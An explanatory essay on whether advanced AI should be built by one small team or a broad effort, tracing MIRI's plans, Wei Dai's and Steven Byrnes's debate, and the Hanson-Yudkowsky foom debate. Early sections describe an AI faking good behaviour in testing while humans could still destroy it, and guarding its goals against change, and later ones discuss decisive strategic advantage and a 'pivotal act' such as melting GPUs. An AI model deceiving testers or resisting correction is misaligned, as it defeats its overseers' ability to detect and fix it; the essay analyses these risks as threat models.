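# Should advanced AI be built by one small team or by a broad, well-funded effort?

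## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that matches capable humans across nearly all mental tasks. Superintelligence is an AI far better than humans at nearly all of them. Since about 2000, people who expect such machines have disagreed about who should build them and how much to spend on the work. Some favour a small team whose members know and trust one another. Others want a government to fund one enormous project, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Still others would spread the money over many groups that answer to different people. Critics object to several of these plans because whoever controls a successful project may gain dangerous power over everyone else.

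Most technologies don't provoke this argument. Dozens of firms can build aircraft, investigators can study the crashes, and regulators can write rules from what they learn. People who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone will be able to learn from failures this way. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong that lists open questions of strategy, says that nobody can try several intelligence explosions and choose the one with the best outcome.

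### How an intelligence explosion would work

The idea of an "intelligence explosion" goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1965. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, opens with Good's paragraph. Good considered a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine than people can. Its successor could do the same, and human ability would soon be far behind. The term now covers any rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI improving AI. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

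Many writers call the intelligence explosion the Singularity. Strictly, the explosion is a mechanism, and the Singularity is the moment when machines smarter than humans begin to drive further progress, after which prediction becomes very hard.

AI that improves AI might still progress only slowly. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), a short paper for a small non-profit called the Singularity Institute, describes two opposing pressures. Each improvement makes the AI better at finding the next one, but the easy improvements come first, so later ones take more effort. A toy equation shows how much depends on the balance between these pressures. Suppose AI's ability at AI research, A, grows at a rate of A^k. If k is 1, ability grows exponentially, like compound interest. If k is below 1, ability still grows, but by a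 smaller percentage each year. If k is above 1, A reaches infinity on a finite date. No physical system can do that, so a limit such as a shortage of chips or electricity would eventually stop the growth, but ability could increase a great deal before then.

Yudkowsky and colleagues use no such equation, and they concede that the rate is hard to estimate. They still expect it to be high, because by the time somebody writes the crucial software, there may be enough spare hardware to run many copies of the AI at high speed. They also point out that humans were the first species able to produce a technological civilisation, and possibly the dumbest that could have. The second reason seems to me weaker than it looks, because it suggests that abilities far above ours are possible but gives little indication of how quickly anything would reach them.

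The speed of an intelligence explosion determines how much depends on one team. If it is too fast for rivals to catch up, the outcome depends mainly on whichever AI first crosses some threshold of ability. This is the first-mover effect. If growth is slower, many AIs of similar ability coexist, and no single team's choices determine much of the outcome.

Even people who took the argument seriously disagreed about the size of the risk. In the discussion under *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a commenter from the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research group at Oxford University, recalled his colleagues' estimates. They gave each link in the chain (AI is possible this century, AI leads to an explosion, the explosion leads to doom) a probability between 20 and 80 percent, and the overall risk came to roughly 10 to 20 percent. Three links at 50 percent each would give 12.5 percent, which is consistent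 with his recollection. These are guesses, but a risk of that size is enough to make people care who runs the project.

### Why the result could be very good or very bad

Yudkowsky and colleagues warn that an AI could kill people without hating them, as a side effect of pursuing an unrelated goal. A superintelligence with access to data networks and robots might take all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for its own purposes, leaving people without the scarce resources they need to live. Such an AI might also behave well for as long as humans could still destroy it, since being destroyed would end any chance of reaching its goal. Its makers would then learn very little from good behaviour in testing. An illegible safety problem is a danger that the people deciding whether to launch a system cannot see or understand, and faked good behaviour is a clear case of one.

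The same ability with better goals could eradicate diseases, lower the risk of nuclear war and let people live richer lives. Yudkowsky and colleagues think that benefits this large, and the competitive advantages of AI, would make a treaty restricting AI hard to enforce, so they concentrate on its goals. Friendly AI is the Singularity Institute's name for a self-improving AI whose goals stay good for humanity.

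"Stay" is the hard part, because the AI may make a million changes to its own code and none of them must be catastrophic. The paper's example is Gandhi, who would probably refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want anyone killed. An AI that can correctly foresee how a change would affect its motives should refuse bad changes for the same reason. But an AI that begins with bad goals would guard those just as carefully.

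Somebody also has to choose the AI's goals. Human values are too complicated to see at a glance, so Yudkowsky and colleagues suggest that an AI might learn them by observing people and asking questions. It should also be able to revise what it learns, because an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

Researchers today mostly use the term "alignment", both for making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend and for the research on how to do so. This is a narrower aim than Friendly AI. If the owner of a perfectly aligned AI wanted to rule the world, the AI would help, and everyone else would be worse off. Solving the technical problem therefore does not settle who should build advanced AI.

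### People, money, control and purpose

Arguments about "small" and "large" projects often conflate the number of people, the size of the budget, who holds control, and whether the money funds safety research or building the AI. A project can be small in one of these respects and large in another.

Safe Superintelligence, the company Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, has over 50 employees and has raised $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). That is up to $140 million per employee. Sutskever's co-founder Daniel Levy regards this as the normal way to make progress: "Deep learning happens when a small, cracked team operates a big computer" (quoted in Dina, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, 2026). A research council with the same $7 billion could give 700 university groups $10 million each, and thousands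 of people would work on the problem without a common boss.

The company is a concentrated team, meaning one organisation with few people and a single chain of command, whatever its budget. The research council's programme is a broad effort, meaning work spread across many people or institutions, whether or not anyone coordinates them.

The number of people working on a project doesn't determine who controls it. A firm with a hundred thousand staff may answer to one chief executive, while a laboratory of thirty may need the consent of a ministry and a foreign partner to start a large experiment. Funders don't always have control either. A state can pay for a project but let a contractor make the decisions, or it can hold a veto without paying anything. A project is centralised if it is the only one in its country or bloc that trains the most advanced models from scratch. Such a project could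 employ tens of thousands of people and still have one of them make the final decision.

Dedicated funding is money that a funder reserves for making advanced AI safe, as opposed to money for AI in general. A grant for safety research may help people understand the danger better, while the same sum spent on training a stronger model may bring the danger closer. In practice, funding can be hard to classify. Sutskever says that his company's model will focus on safety, so one could count the whole $7 billion as safety money or none of it, depending on whether one believes that a company can make superintelligence safe by being the one to build it.

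### Who builds the most advanced models in late 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most advanced public models, and S&P Global (2026) described the first two in March as largely dominating the supply. Their money comes from investors, customers and the profits of older businesses. Anthropic (2026) reported that its stock market debut in November and a private share sale alongside it raised about $119.5 billion before expenses. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, paid $26 billion of that. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put the company's value at the first day's close at roughly $1.75 trillion, while Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) put it at $1.3 trillion. Both used a share price of about $97, so they must have counted different numbers of shares.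 PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and later $11.5 billion in one quarter. OpenAI's latest target for a private valuation was $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Spending on data centres and other equipment is larger still. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) totalled the 2026 forecasts of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 to $740 billion. Not all of that goes to AI, but AI drives the increase, and Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026) noted that the spending had pushed Amazon's free cash flow to minus $42.4 billion over the past year.

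These sums fit poorly with an assumption of the early debate. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues suspected that AI was primarily a software problem and would require new insight more than faster machines. If so, a few brilliant people with modest computers might build advanced AI first. The companies of 2026 are investing heavily in machines as well as insight. So is Safe Superintelligence, which told Dina's readers nothing about a product but announced that Nvidia's investment would let it multiply its computing power tenfold in a year. It still looks possible for a small staff to build the most advanced AI, but much less so on a small budget. Some safety research, especially theory, remains cheap.

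### Three claims

Three claims run through the disagreement, and people often accept one while rejecting another:

1. The work deserves large, coordinated resources.
2. A small organisation may be the right vehicle for it.
3. Concentrated control is itself a danger.

The case for large, coordinated resources rests on the stakes and a worry about rivalry. Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted better methods of international cooperation because the winner of an arms race might be "the competitor most willing to trade off safety measures for speed". Even so, more money might not help. A field's absorptive capacity is how much money it can spend usefully, given its people and its worked-out proposals. Beyond that point, extra grants pay for weaker work. A budget that covers training as well as safety research could also speed up the race it was supposed to slow.

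The case for a small organisation is strongest if the first-mover effect is real, because a few careful people might then do more good by arriving first than a larger group could do afterwards. A small team can also keep secrets more easily. *AI Risk and Opportunity* includes the question of which open problems are safe to discuss and which are potentially dangerous, and a team that takes this question seriously will want few members. But a small team also has fewer chances to notice a mistake, which is a serious drawback when the worst dangers may be illegible. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that their institute was too small to do all the needed research, and they hoped to start research programmes that others would continue.

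The worry about control is that a team that succeeds in building an aligned superintelligence might have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it override everyone else. *AI Risk and Opportunity* asks how anyone can be sure that a Friendly AI team will be altruistic. The commenter from Oxford offered three answers. The first, "do it ourselves", will reassure only people who already trust the speaker. The other two are to make altruism normal in the field or to make it serve the builders' own interests.

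The first two claims are compatible, since a small team can have a very large budget. It is harder to reconcile the case for a small organisation with the worry about control, because a concentrated team is attractive partly for its single chain of command. Hiring more people wouldn't remove the difficulty if they all answered to the same office. Dividing control among several independent projects might, but those projects can race one another, and the race was a main reason for wanting coordination. How many projects there should be therefore depends a good deal on whether one worries more that the winner will be reckless or that it will be unaccountable.

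## The Singularity Institute's plan for a small team

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. For much of that time Yudkowsky expected a small team, probably his own, to build the first superintelligence and make it Friendly, although his first plan called for an entire industry.

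### From an open industry to a private team

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) wanted AI to arrive before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom). He proposed a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and keeps redesigning itself until it is more intelligent. He set a deadline of 2010 but preferred 2005.

He thought no single project with a realistic budget could write a mind, because debugging the basic tools would use up all its money. So he proposed giving away the core software. Volunteers would improve it, as they had improved the operating system Linux, and companies would join in because an AI that helped programmers find bugs would save them money. He rejected venture capital partly because an investor would probably insist on keeping the design private, which would leave the project with ten paid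 developers instead of one paid developer and a thousand volunteers.

The institute was to be the non-profit core of this effort. Yudkowsky warned that even the order of magnitude of his budget figures was a guess.

| Money | What the institute could do |
|---|---|
| $1,000 to $12,000 | Register as a charity, with no paid work yet |
| $100,000 to $1 million | Employ at least two full-time developers, one of them Yudkowsky |
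| About $10 million | Employ development teams and writers in a central office |
| $100 million to $1 billion or more | Reach the Singularity, perhaps ahead of nanotechnological war |

For comparison he looked at the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology charity that spent $404,000 in 1997 and listed 11 staff in 1999.

After the institute opened, Yudkowsky added a note to the plan that reversed much of it. A private research team would now design the seed AI, the institute no longer intended to publish its code, and the AI industry might be unnecessary. The open plan became a fallback. He explained that he understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources than he had believed, so the small team did not begin as a safety measure.

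### From speed to safety

According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, its founders wanted smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. MIRI says it turned to alignment around 2003.

The change was more gradual than that date suggests. By June 2001, Yudkowsky had already written *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a near-book-length design for an AI that would help people and not harm them. Its safety measures could not depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, since a self-improving AI would outgrow both. He also thought designers should assume they could not restrain the AI by force. Ideally, the AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were mistaken about what that was.

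An AI that could correct its programmers' moral mistakes would make the choice of programmers less important, which helps explain how a few people could feel entitled to try building one. But those same programmers would have to give the AI that ability.

Yudkowsky did not conclude from the danger that people should stop developing AI. In the contents list, he put a plus sign beside selective support and minus signs beside regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology).

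### The argument of 2008

Yudkowsky (2008) set out the strategic case in a chapter of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He sorted strategies for reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate:

- A unanimous strategy fails if a single person or small group refuses to go along with it.
- A majoritarian strategy needs most members of some large group, such as a country's voters or the world's governments, to act in a certain way.
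- A local strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to complete a particular task.

His argument for a local strategy then runs roughly as follows:

1. Unanimous strategies don't work, because somebody eventually defects.
2. Majoritarian strategies sometimes work, but they take decades and some luck, and they fail if one defector can cause a global catastrophe.
3. The first AI to cross some threshold of ability could wipe out humanity if it were unfriendly. If it were Friendly, it could stop a hostile AI from doing so.
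4. People therefore need to get Friendly AI right only once, but they must do it before anyone builds an AI to a lower standard.
5. A local effort could in principle achieve this, and a hundred million dollars, though hard to raise, is much easier to obtain than global political change.
6. Work done to prepare for a sudden jump in AI ability would still be useful if growth were slow. A strategy designed for slow growth could be fatal if the jump came.
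7. The best course is therefore a local effort to make the first AI Friendly.

The conclusion depends on both halves of premise 3, the first-mover effect. If one unfriendly AI could destroy humanity but no Friendly AI could prevent people from building more AIs, they would keep building them until one was fatal. If no single AI could do catastrophic damage, researchers could copy one another's successes, legislators could require them to report their safety methods, and it might be enough for most AIs to be Friendly. Yudkowsky accepted this and said he would switch to a majoritarian strategy if no sharp jump occurred.

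His evidence for the first-mover effect was only suggestive. Humans are only slightly ahead of chimpanzees in evolutionary terms and ended up with all the technology, but it took them a great many generations. To show how an AI might do it faster, he imagined one that thinks a million times as fast as a person and so does over 19,000 years of thinking in a week. It might work out how proteins fold and build nanotechnology from them. He said that he had made this scenario up and could not calculate the probability of a sharp jump, though he thought it likely. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that any small team could get so far ahead of the rest of the world.

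The hundred-million-dollar figure supports the argument less than it seems to, because raising the money is only a start. Yudkowsky himself called the technical problem extremely difficult. One would want to compare the chance that a hundred million dollars produces the first Friendly AI with the chance that a political campaign prevents an unfriendly one, but he estimated neither. A "local" strategy is one that needs no cooperation from outside, so even a government project with 100,000 employees would count. To get from one successful project to one small team, a reader also has to believe that AI depends more on insight than on machines. The institute believed this, but it looks much less plausible now that the leading companies spend so heavily on data centres.

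### Wei Dai's five objections

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, began arguing against the plan in 2004. He suggested that the institute might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and looking into ways of enhancing human intelligence. Late in 2025 he returned to the dispute on the forum LessWrong. Defenders of the plan can say that nobody knew in 2013 how hard alignment would be, so it was worth trying in case it was easy. Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, replied that the plan was bad even if alignment was easy, for five reasons:

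1. The team would have relied on its own metaethics, meaning a theory of what moral claims are and what could make them true. Philosophers still disagree about this, and the team's answer was new or controversial.
2. A small team was unlikely to find every illegible safety problem in time.
3. Success would have given a small group the power to change or destroy the world.
4. Most people would not have trusted the group to do this if they had known about it.
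5. The plan predictably inspired others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and it made calls for a pause harder to hear.

The second objection leads to a dilemma. Even if the team finished its AI and found no fault in it, hidden faults might remain, and a few people could not rule them out with enough confidence to risk everyone's life. The team would have to either never launch the AI, which would make the project pointless, or launch it recklessly. Dai compares this with cryptography, where researchers have published proofs that a system is secure and colleagues with every incentive to find a flaw have checked them. Years later, somebody has broken the system because the proof relied on a false assumption. Cryptography is also much simpler and better understood than Friendly AI. Dai would be more comfortable if thousands of excellent researchers examined a design over years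 or decades, but a team that needed speed and secrecy could never have allowed that.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who worked with the institute, had offered a partial answer about 14 years earlier. He thought one of the main reasons to organise a small team was to have people who could abandon a design if they couldn't show it was safe. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks events proved Shulman right, because MIRI later gave up a line of research that wasn't working. This is some evidence of good judgement. But MIRI stopped because its approach had plainly failed, whereas Dai is worried about a team that believes it has succeeded. Dai thinks it was lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas fell so far short, because a design that almost worked might have tempted MIRI into a fatal launch.

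The confidence a team needs before launching its AI depends on what happens if it waits. Suppose the team puts the chance of a good outcome at 30 percent if it launches and 10 percent if it lets a rival launch first. Launching would triple the chance of a good outcome and still end in disaster 70 percent of the time. Someone who accepted both estimates could launch without being reckless in the ordinary sense. But both estimates come from the team itself. Dai points out that people tend to see themselves as careful and others as reckless, so every team in a race could make the same calculation and conclude that it should launch first.

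### Permission to build

Dai's fourth objection has a modern counterpart in the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. A small team working in secret could get neither the consensus nor the public support.

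The institute's first plan fell far short of this standard. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky wrote that it might be best if the Singularity never became a public issue. If legislators restricted AI, he was prepared to move the work to Australia or China, or to let programmers continue anonymously. He wrote this before he turned to AI safety, but the later plan still gave the public no way to refuse.

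One commenter who had signed the Statement still told Dai that a team with a real, thoroughly checked solution should probably go ahead despite public distrust. The commenter thought that nobody should build AGI, but that if someone is going to do it anyway, a group that knows how to align it may be right to get there first. Dai replied that he might have been more forgiving if MIRI had said at the time that nobody should build AGI, but he could not remember it doing so.

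### Did the institute inspire its rivals?

Dai bases the claim about DeepMind on an article about Shane Legg. Legg came across the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010, after Yudkowsky made an introduction to the investor Peter Thiel.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Dai in a comment he described as about three-quarters honest opinion and one-quarter devil's advocacy. He argues that the institute could have tried to build a Friendly AI without telling people that superintelligence matters, or the reverse, and he thinks the talk and the introduction had nothing to do with building. He doubts that Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind founder, was trying to beat MIRI to superintelligence. He thinks Hassabis more likely expected MIRI to build nothing powerful, and he notes that DeepMind's research went in a very different direction. Byrnes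 also points out that Dai recommended publicity in 2004.

Byrnes seems right that the institute's plan to build advanced AI contributed little to DeepMind's founding. The institute probably helped the company in other ways, and its publicity may have both brought superintelligence closer and created the field of alignment. Dai has less support for his claim that the plan drowned out calls for a pause, and another commenter asked him for examples.

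### Would anything else have been better?

One commenter had always understood the argument for the plan to be that it was very bad but every other plan was worse. If so, listing the plan's faults proves little until someone compares the plan with an alternative.

Byrnes considers a "CERN for AI", an international laboratory modelled on the European centre for particle physics. He grants that its procedure would be fairer, but he expects its staff to invent their own metaethics, overlook illegible problems and end up within reach of enormous power. Most of the world might still object to the risk, and if the laboratory waited for everyone to agree, someone else would build superintelligence first. Byrnes expects no better outcome from the laboratory than from the MIRI of 2010, and probably a much worse one.

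He has a point about power, since key people in any successful project might be able to seize it. He is less convincing about hidden faults. A large laboratory could pay rival groups to attack each design, which would give it more chances to find faults, though the groups might still miss some. His pessimism also depends on his belief that superintelligence needs ideas but little computing power. If it needs huge data centres, governments can see who is building them, and a careful laboratory has less reason to fear an unknown competitor.

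Dai's alternative was to delay AI and use cloning or embryo selection to raise a generation of exceptionally able people who could work on the problem as adults. Yudkowsky had considered a version of this in his 2008 chapter, but feared that biological enhancement would take too long and that regulators would forbid the experiments. He compared upgrading a brain to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747, which would be harder than building the aircraft. But he was not very confident, and wrote that he might change jobs if someone found a safer and easier way to enhance people.

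Byrnes objects that living geniuses have done more for dangerous AI than for safe AI, and that more of them would speed up both kinds of research and bring about the same outcome sooner. Habryka now thinks that enhancement looks like a much better bet than building a Friendly AI directly. Dai's proposal depends heavily on delaying AI, because embryos take at least twenty years to become researchers and their intelligence would hardly matter if AI couldn't be held back that long.

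### What the plan actually was

The participants also disagree about what MIRI intended. Dai first described its plan as building a Friendly AI "to take over the world", but changed the phrase to "world-altering" after Habryka objected. Habryka, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about ten years, understood them to be trying to make technical progress on alignment, create a public research field and help important decision-makers think more sanely. The institute's description of itself in 2010 fits his account fairly well, since Yudkowsky and colleagues listed its activities as "research, education, and conferences".

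Dai's side can cite blunter statements. The institute's founding mission was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI. In a video that was online by 2011, Yudkowsky described his job as working out how to build a Friendly AI and then building it. He said someone had to do it, and "'Someone' is us." In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, wrote that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI, "or at least, a functional equivalent", creating Friendly AI.

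Other records from 2013 show a more qualified position. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser compromised on new bylaws under which MIRI would build such an AI only "as necessary", and Muehlhauser hoped it would never be necessary. That year, Yudkowsky told Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had assessed the institute, that the work did not have to happen at MIRI. But he had little hope of handing safety results to an unrelated AI project decades later, and wanted to gather people who would do the work themselves.

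The goal also changed. The original Friendly AI was to be a "sovereign", which would act on its own judgement for humanity's benefit. By June 2015 Yudkowsky was writing about a "task AGI", a more limited system that carries out particular jobs for its operators. They would use it for a "pivotal act", a single action large enough to stop anyone else from destroying the world with AI. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, remembers colleagues discussing whether to melt all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. She suggested using AI to earn billions of dollars and was told that this was far too small. Dai thinks melting the chips would also fail, because people would start making new ones the next day.

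The documents mostly support Dai for the years up to 2013, when Yudkowsky meant MIRI, or a group very like it, to build the AI. They don't show that everyone at MIRI shared his intention, or that MIRI was close to having the means. Muehlhauser thought at about that time that MIRI was still years away from recruiting a Friendly AI team. The evidence for the later period is thinner, and Habryka may well be right that MIRI was mostly advising whoever would build the AI first. This makes little difference to the worry about control, because somebody would still be operating the task AGI. Yudkowsky conceded in describing the design that its users would face temptation for as long as they used it, whereas with a sovereign people would face temptation mainly while building it.

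### Six conditions for an adequate project

Yudkowsky had been complaining that a researcher who wanted to serve the common good had no project to join, and in November 2017 an AI researcher asked him what a good AGI project would look like. His answer, *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, names six conditions and describes several levels of performance on each. MIRI published it in 2022.

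| Condition | What counts as adequate |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in charge, including the whole board, understands how difficult and dangerous alignment is |
| Research closure | Every member accepts secrecy, and people learn only what they need to know |
| Operational security | A major government could not quietly steal the code without an unusual effort |
| Commitment to the common good | Leaders put not destroying or harming humanity before the other good things they would like to do |
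| Alignment mindset | A technical lead who has proved able to invent deep safety measures has almost unlimited influence |
| Resources | The project is two years ahead of everyone else |

The plan calls for secrecy because Yudkowsky expected a period of at least a year in which the project could build a dangerous AGI but could not yet align one well enough to protect the world. During that time, anyone who stole the code could remove the safeguards and run it at full power. Leaked ideas would be nearly as bad, because a rival might then need only a tenth of the labour to build an unaligned version. On this view, alliances don't help much, because if a project with strict secrecy merges with a looser one, the combined project is only as secure as the looser one.

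By this time Yudkowsky had clearly given up on the idea of a small team with little money. He thought DeepMind was the obvious candidate for having adequate resources, and that there might be some hope if a closed, well-guarded group formed within DeepMind under trustworthy leaders. Few people would be trusted with the work, but they would have a very large amount of money and computing power.

He also considered a single global Manhattan Project with far more researchers and computing power than anyone else, which could spend ten extra years on alignment. He labelled it "Unrealistic" and advised people not to attempt it. He thought nobody could set one up under trustworthy command, so the attempt would only create a more dangerous competitor. If the project did align its AGI, he thought the people likely to be in charge might use it to cause something worse than extinction.

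The same fear applies to his preferred project. The first task AGI would be hard to supervise and could not defend itself against a true superintelligence, so its operators would have to prevent everyone else from building one. They would hold a veto over every major use of AGI, including any attempt to enhance human intelligence or build a better AI. Yudkowsky accepted this, which is why he cared so much about who the operators were. But he gave outsiders no good way to judge whether they were the right people. He admitted that ordinary cautious people may be unable to recognise the alignment mindset in someone else, and that in practice a project would have to trust him, his colleague Nate Soares or possibly the researcher Paul Christiano to supply it. Dai's complaint about overconfidence is hard to dismiss here, because a funder who lacks the expertise to judge the work has to judge the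 person, and a mistaken expert can sound as confident as one who is right.

MIRI's official strategy that year was less strict about size. MIRI thought AGI might come from anything between a small start-up and a large multinational collaboration, and it knew of no existing project that met all six conditions. Rob Bensinger, a MIRI staff member, quoted this strategy in the comments on the LessWrong version of the list, Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions* (2022).

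### Secret research, then a halt

In 2017 MIRI also began a new research programme that relied more on writing software and sought foundations for AI that people could understand and align from the start. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its results private by default, because a better understanding of alignment might also help others build more capable AI, and because researchers could think more freely if they didn't have to consider whether each idea was safe to publish. The policy meant that few outsiders could look for mistakes, which Dai had worried about.

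In December 2020 Soares reported that the programme had largely failed. MIRI began looking for another plan, but by 2022 neither Soares nor Yudkowsky knew of a research direction promising enough to work on themselves. In his comments under *Six Dimensions*, Bensinger then hoped that hundreds of people, rather than a single secret team, would try hundreds of approaches, so that the field could move towards whatever worked.

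Someone asked him whether MIRI should therefore hire many more researchers, including some who were merely good. He answered that MIRI was short of people with promising new ideas and of managers who could run large alignment projects without much help. MIRI would consider it crazy to leave anyone with a glimmer of a good idea unfunded, but it found few such people. This shortage limited how much funding MIRI could put to use, and a bigger budget would not have fixed it quickly.

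In 2023 MIRI changed course again and made its main aim an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, with policy and public communication likely to take priority over research. In the 2008 chapter Yudkowsky had written that halting a technology tends to require a unanimous strategy, which he considered impossible. The prospects for a halt may be somewhat better now if superintelligence needs data centres that cost billions of dollars, because the governments that control the chips and electricity could enforce a halt without everyone's consent. If Byrnes is right that superintelligence mainly needs ideas, governments would have to find and stop every small team that had those ideas.

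## Hanson and Yudkowsky on whether a small team could outrun the world

Yudkowsky's plan for a small team relied on the first-mover effect, so it needed one AI to get far ahead before anyone could copy it. He debated this with the economist Robin Hanson in November and December 2008 on a blog they both wrote for. Their posts fill most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for a very rapid rise in an AI's ability.

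Hanson and Yudkowsky both took very fast growth seriously. Hanson thought past trends gave reason to watch for a transition in the next century to a world economy growing a hundred to a thousand times faster. But Yudkowsky expected fast growth to happen inside a single project, while Hanson expected it across the whole economy.

### A firm that improves its own tools

Hanson asked readers to imagine they were venture capitalists reading a business plan from a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to spend millions improving them, use the better tools to improve them again, and keep the main results to itself. It may sell a few minor patents along the way, but it won't properly enter the market until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that UberTool had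 even a tiny chance. He wrote that sets of tools do sometimes improve together, but the burst usually ends quickly, and he counted at most three such bursts in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at thinking, including about how to build better computer tools. After years of work, his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and an early form of the web in 1968. Few groups have had such a head start on such a useful technology. But Hanson's *Friendly Teams* (2008) recounts that Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that seeing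 modern software in advance would have changed much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Engelbart is only one case, and he never tried to take over the world. But Yudkowsky accepted that an UberTool run by people would fail. He thought Engelbart's tools made writing and editing easier, but people still had to do the hard part of inventing with the same brains. A firm also gets most of its technology from outside. If it creates 1 percent of the progress it uses, getting 50 percent better at creating progress speeds up the total by only half a percent.

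Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI would escape this limit because the AI would do the inventing. His argument therefore only requires a few brilliant people to build one machine that can outwork everyone else.

### Why one AI might pull ahead

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond. A bondholder who spends $10 of interest each year has received $30 after three years, while one who buys more bonds with each payment earns compound interest. People have reinvested their knowledge and tools this way for centuries, but they have hardly changed the brains that produce them. An AI could change the part of itself that makes the improvements.

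Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI either to stall almost immediately or to improve very rapidly. For example, a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine, may become 50 percent faster by optimising its own code and then stall, because the extra speed doesn't help it find another improvement. He thought steady growth at a pace people could follow was unlikely, because returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate.

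Yudkowsky also expected sudden jumps. An AI that learned to do AI research could redesign itself using real understanding, and it could rent computers or break into poorly defended ones. He imagined an AI spreading onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, whereas our ancestors' brains took about five million years to grow fivefold.

Hanson found the mathematics unpersuasive. In an economy, dozens of things speed one another up, and the total still usually grows exponentially. Anyone who picks out two of them and ignores diminishing returns can get an equation that goes to infinity. If a project found twenty deep ideas and each one doubled its AI's effectiveness, the AI would become about a million times as effective (2^20), but Hanson thought that was still nowhere near enough to overtake the world. He also saw no sign of such a series of ideas in AI research, where people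 kept recycling a few designs and gave their systems too little knowledge.

Yudkowsky declined to give a quantitative forecast because small variations in the process could have large effects. That is reasonable, but it left him without an answer to Hanson's question about how many insights there were and how quickly a team could find them.

### Could rivals keep up?

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of what makes a contest unequal. The winner's lead is larger if success depends on a few crucial design choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. The lead is smaller if competitors buy from one another, learn one another's secrets and use common standards, which make leaked information easier to apply. Hanson thought information had leaked much more freely in the farming and industrial revolutions than in earlier transitions, such as the one in which our form of life eliminated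 every other. He expected AI firms to have customers, share components and copy good ideas. The whole industry might then grow very fast without any one project leaving the others behind.

Yudkowsky replied that it would be hard for AIs to share what they had learned. Two AIs that see an apple for the first time may each form a concept of it, but they store it differently, so neither can simply copy the other's thoughts. An improvement to one AI's code might be useless to an AI with a different design. Hanson answered that new technologies usually begin in many incompatible forms and then converge on a standard one.

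Secrecy also costs money, because a company that refuses to sell its best technology loses income to rivals, who can spend it on research. But a company can sell access to an AI without revealing how the AI works, so it can sometimes earn money and keep its lead.

### When a six-month lead becomes decisive

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to override everyone else. The holder may be the team, or the AI if the team can't control it. Whether a head start grows into such a lead depends on how fast the leader improves and how much rivals can copy from it.

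Here is an example with invented numbers. Alder and Birch are equally capable projects until Alder discovers a method of self-improvement, which Birch will discover six months later. Let g be Alder's lead in doublings, so Alder is 2^g times as capable as Birch. Each month Alder gains *a* doublings on Birch, and then leaks let Birch close a share L of the gap. The new lead is (g + *a*) × (1 − L). Suppose Alder can override Birch once it is 50 times as capable.

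| Alder's extra growth | Nothing leaks | 20% of the gap closes each month | 50% of the gap closes each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doubling in six months | 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |
| One doubling a month | 64 times | 7.7 times | 2 times |
| Two doublings a month | 4,096 times | 60 times | 3.9 times |

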